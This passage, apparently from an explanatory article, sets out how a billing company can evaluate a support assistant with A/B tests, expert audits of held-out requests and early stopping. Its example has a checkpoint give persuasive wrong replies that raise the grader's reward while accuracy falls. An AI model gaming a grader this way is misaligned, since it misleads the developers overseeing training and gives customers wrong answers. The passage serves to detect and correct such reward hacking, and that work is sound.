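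A worse version can get a lower thumbs-down rate by driving dissatisfied customers away. Suppose each group has 10,000 customers who would each send five messages, and 1,000 of them are dissatisfied and press thumbs down on a tenth of the replies they receive. With the old version, everyone stays, and the group gives 500 thumbs-downs on 50,000 replies, a rate of 1 per cent. If the new version frustrates the same 1,000 into leaving after one reply, the group gives 100 thumbs-downs on 46,000 replies, or about 0.2 per cent. The company should therefore also count how many of the customers it assigned to each version are still using the assistant. In billing support that count is ambiguous, because customers also stop writing when their problem is solved.

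Divekar reports a case where an audit and an A/B test agreed. Amazon ranked three variants of a search system using 8,400 verdicts from a language model and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. The model's verdicts alone could not separate the variants. An A/B test confirmed the corrected ranking, and the best variant raised daily sales by about 4 per cent. This is encouraging, but a random guess would order three variants correctly one time in six, and higher sales do not necessarily mean more relevant results.

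A company can combine the two methods to estimate how changing the model version affects accuracy. It randomly assigns customers to versions, and experts then check a random sample of replies from each group without knowing which version wrote them.

### A procedure for the billing company

Before training, the company draws 400 random requests from its log and saves the account records and policies that applied to each. Experts write down the correct amount, date and action. The developers remove these conversations and any near-copies from the training data, and don't use them to tune the grader. If they want to use known answers to stabilise training, they need a separate labelled set. The old version replied correctly to 80 per cent of the 400 requests, which is the starting accuracy.

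During training, each saved checkpoint answers the same 400 requests. The developers record the average proxy reward on these replies, and experts judge whether the replies are right. Writing the original answers takes 40 hours at six minutes a request. If checking a new reply against them takes one minute, each checkpoint adds about seven hours of checking.

Training should stop when the reward is still rising but audited accuracy has fallen clearly below its best earlier value. A reasonable threshold is two standard errors of the paired difference. In the example with persuasive wrong replies, accuracy falls from 95 to 91 per cent while the reward rises from 0.80 to 0.82. If 6 per cent of the experts' verdicts change between those checkpoints, the standard error is about 1.2 points. The four-point drop then exceeds the threshold of about 2.4 points, and the company should go back to the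 earlier checkpoint. If accuracy stays flat as the reward rises, there is little reason to continue.

Stopping early avoids the damage but, as Rentschler and Roberts note, does not fix the grader's weakness, and the next training run may exploit it again. Before restarting, the developers should read other replies that earned a high reward, find the wrong ones and correct the grader.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also overstates its accuracy. If ten checkpoints were all 80 per cent accurate and the company audited each on a separate sample of 400 requests, the highest score would average about 83 per cent by luck. Using the same requests for every checkpoint reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

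After release, the company should draw a fresh random sample from the new log, which also includes requests and policies that didn't exist before. If 336 of 400 replies are right, accuracy is 84 per cent, plus or minus 3.6 points. That is 4 points above the original 80 per cent, plus or minus 5.3, so this sample is too small to confirm that the new version is better. To find out, the company could keep the old version running for a random group of customers and label about 1,445 replies from each version. At six minutes each, labelling all 2,890 replies would take 289 hours. The 400 fresh labels are still useful because they would reveal a serious failure, such as a fall to 70 per cent, within a week of expert work.
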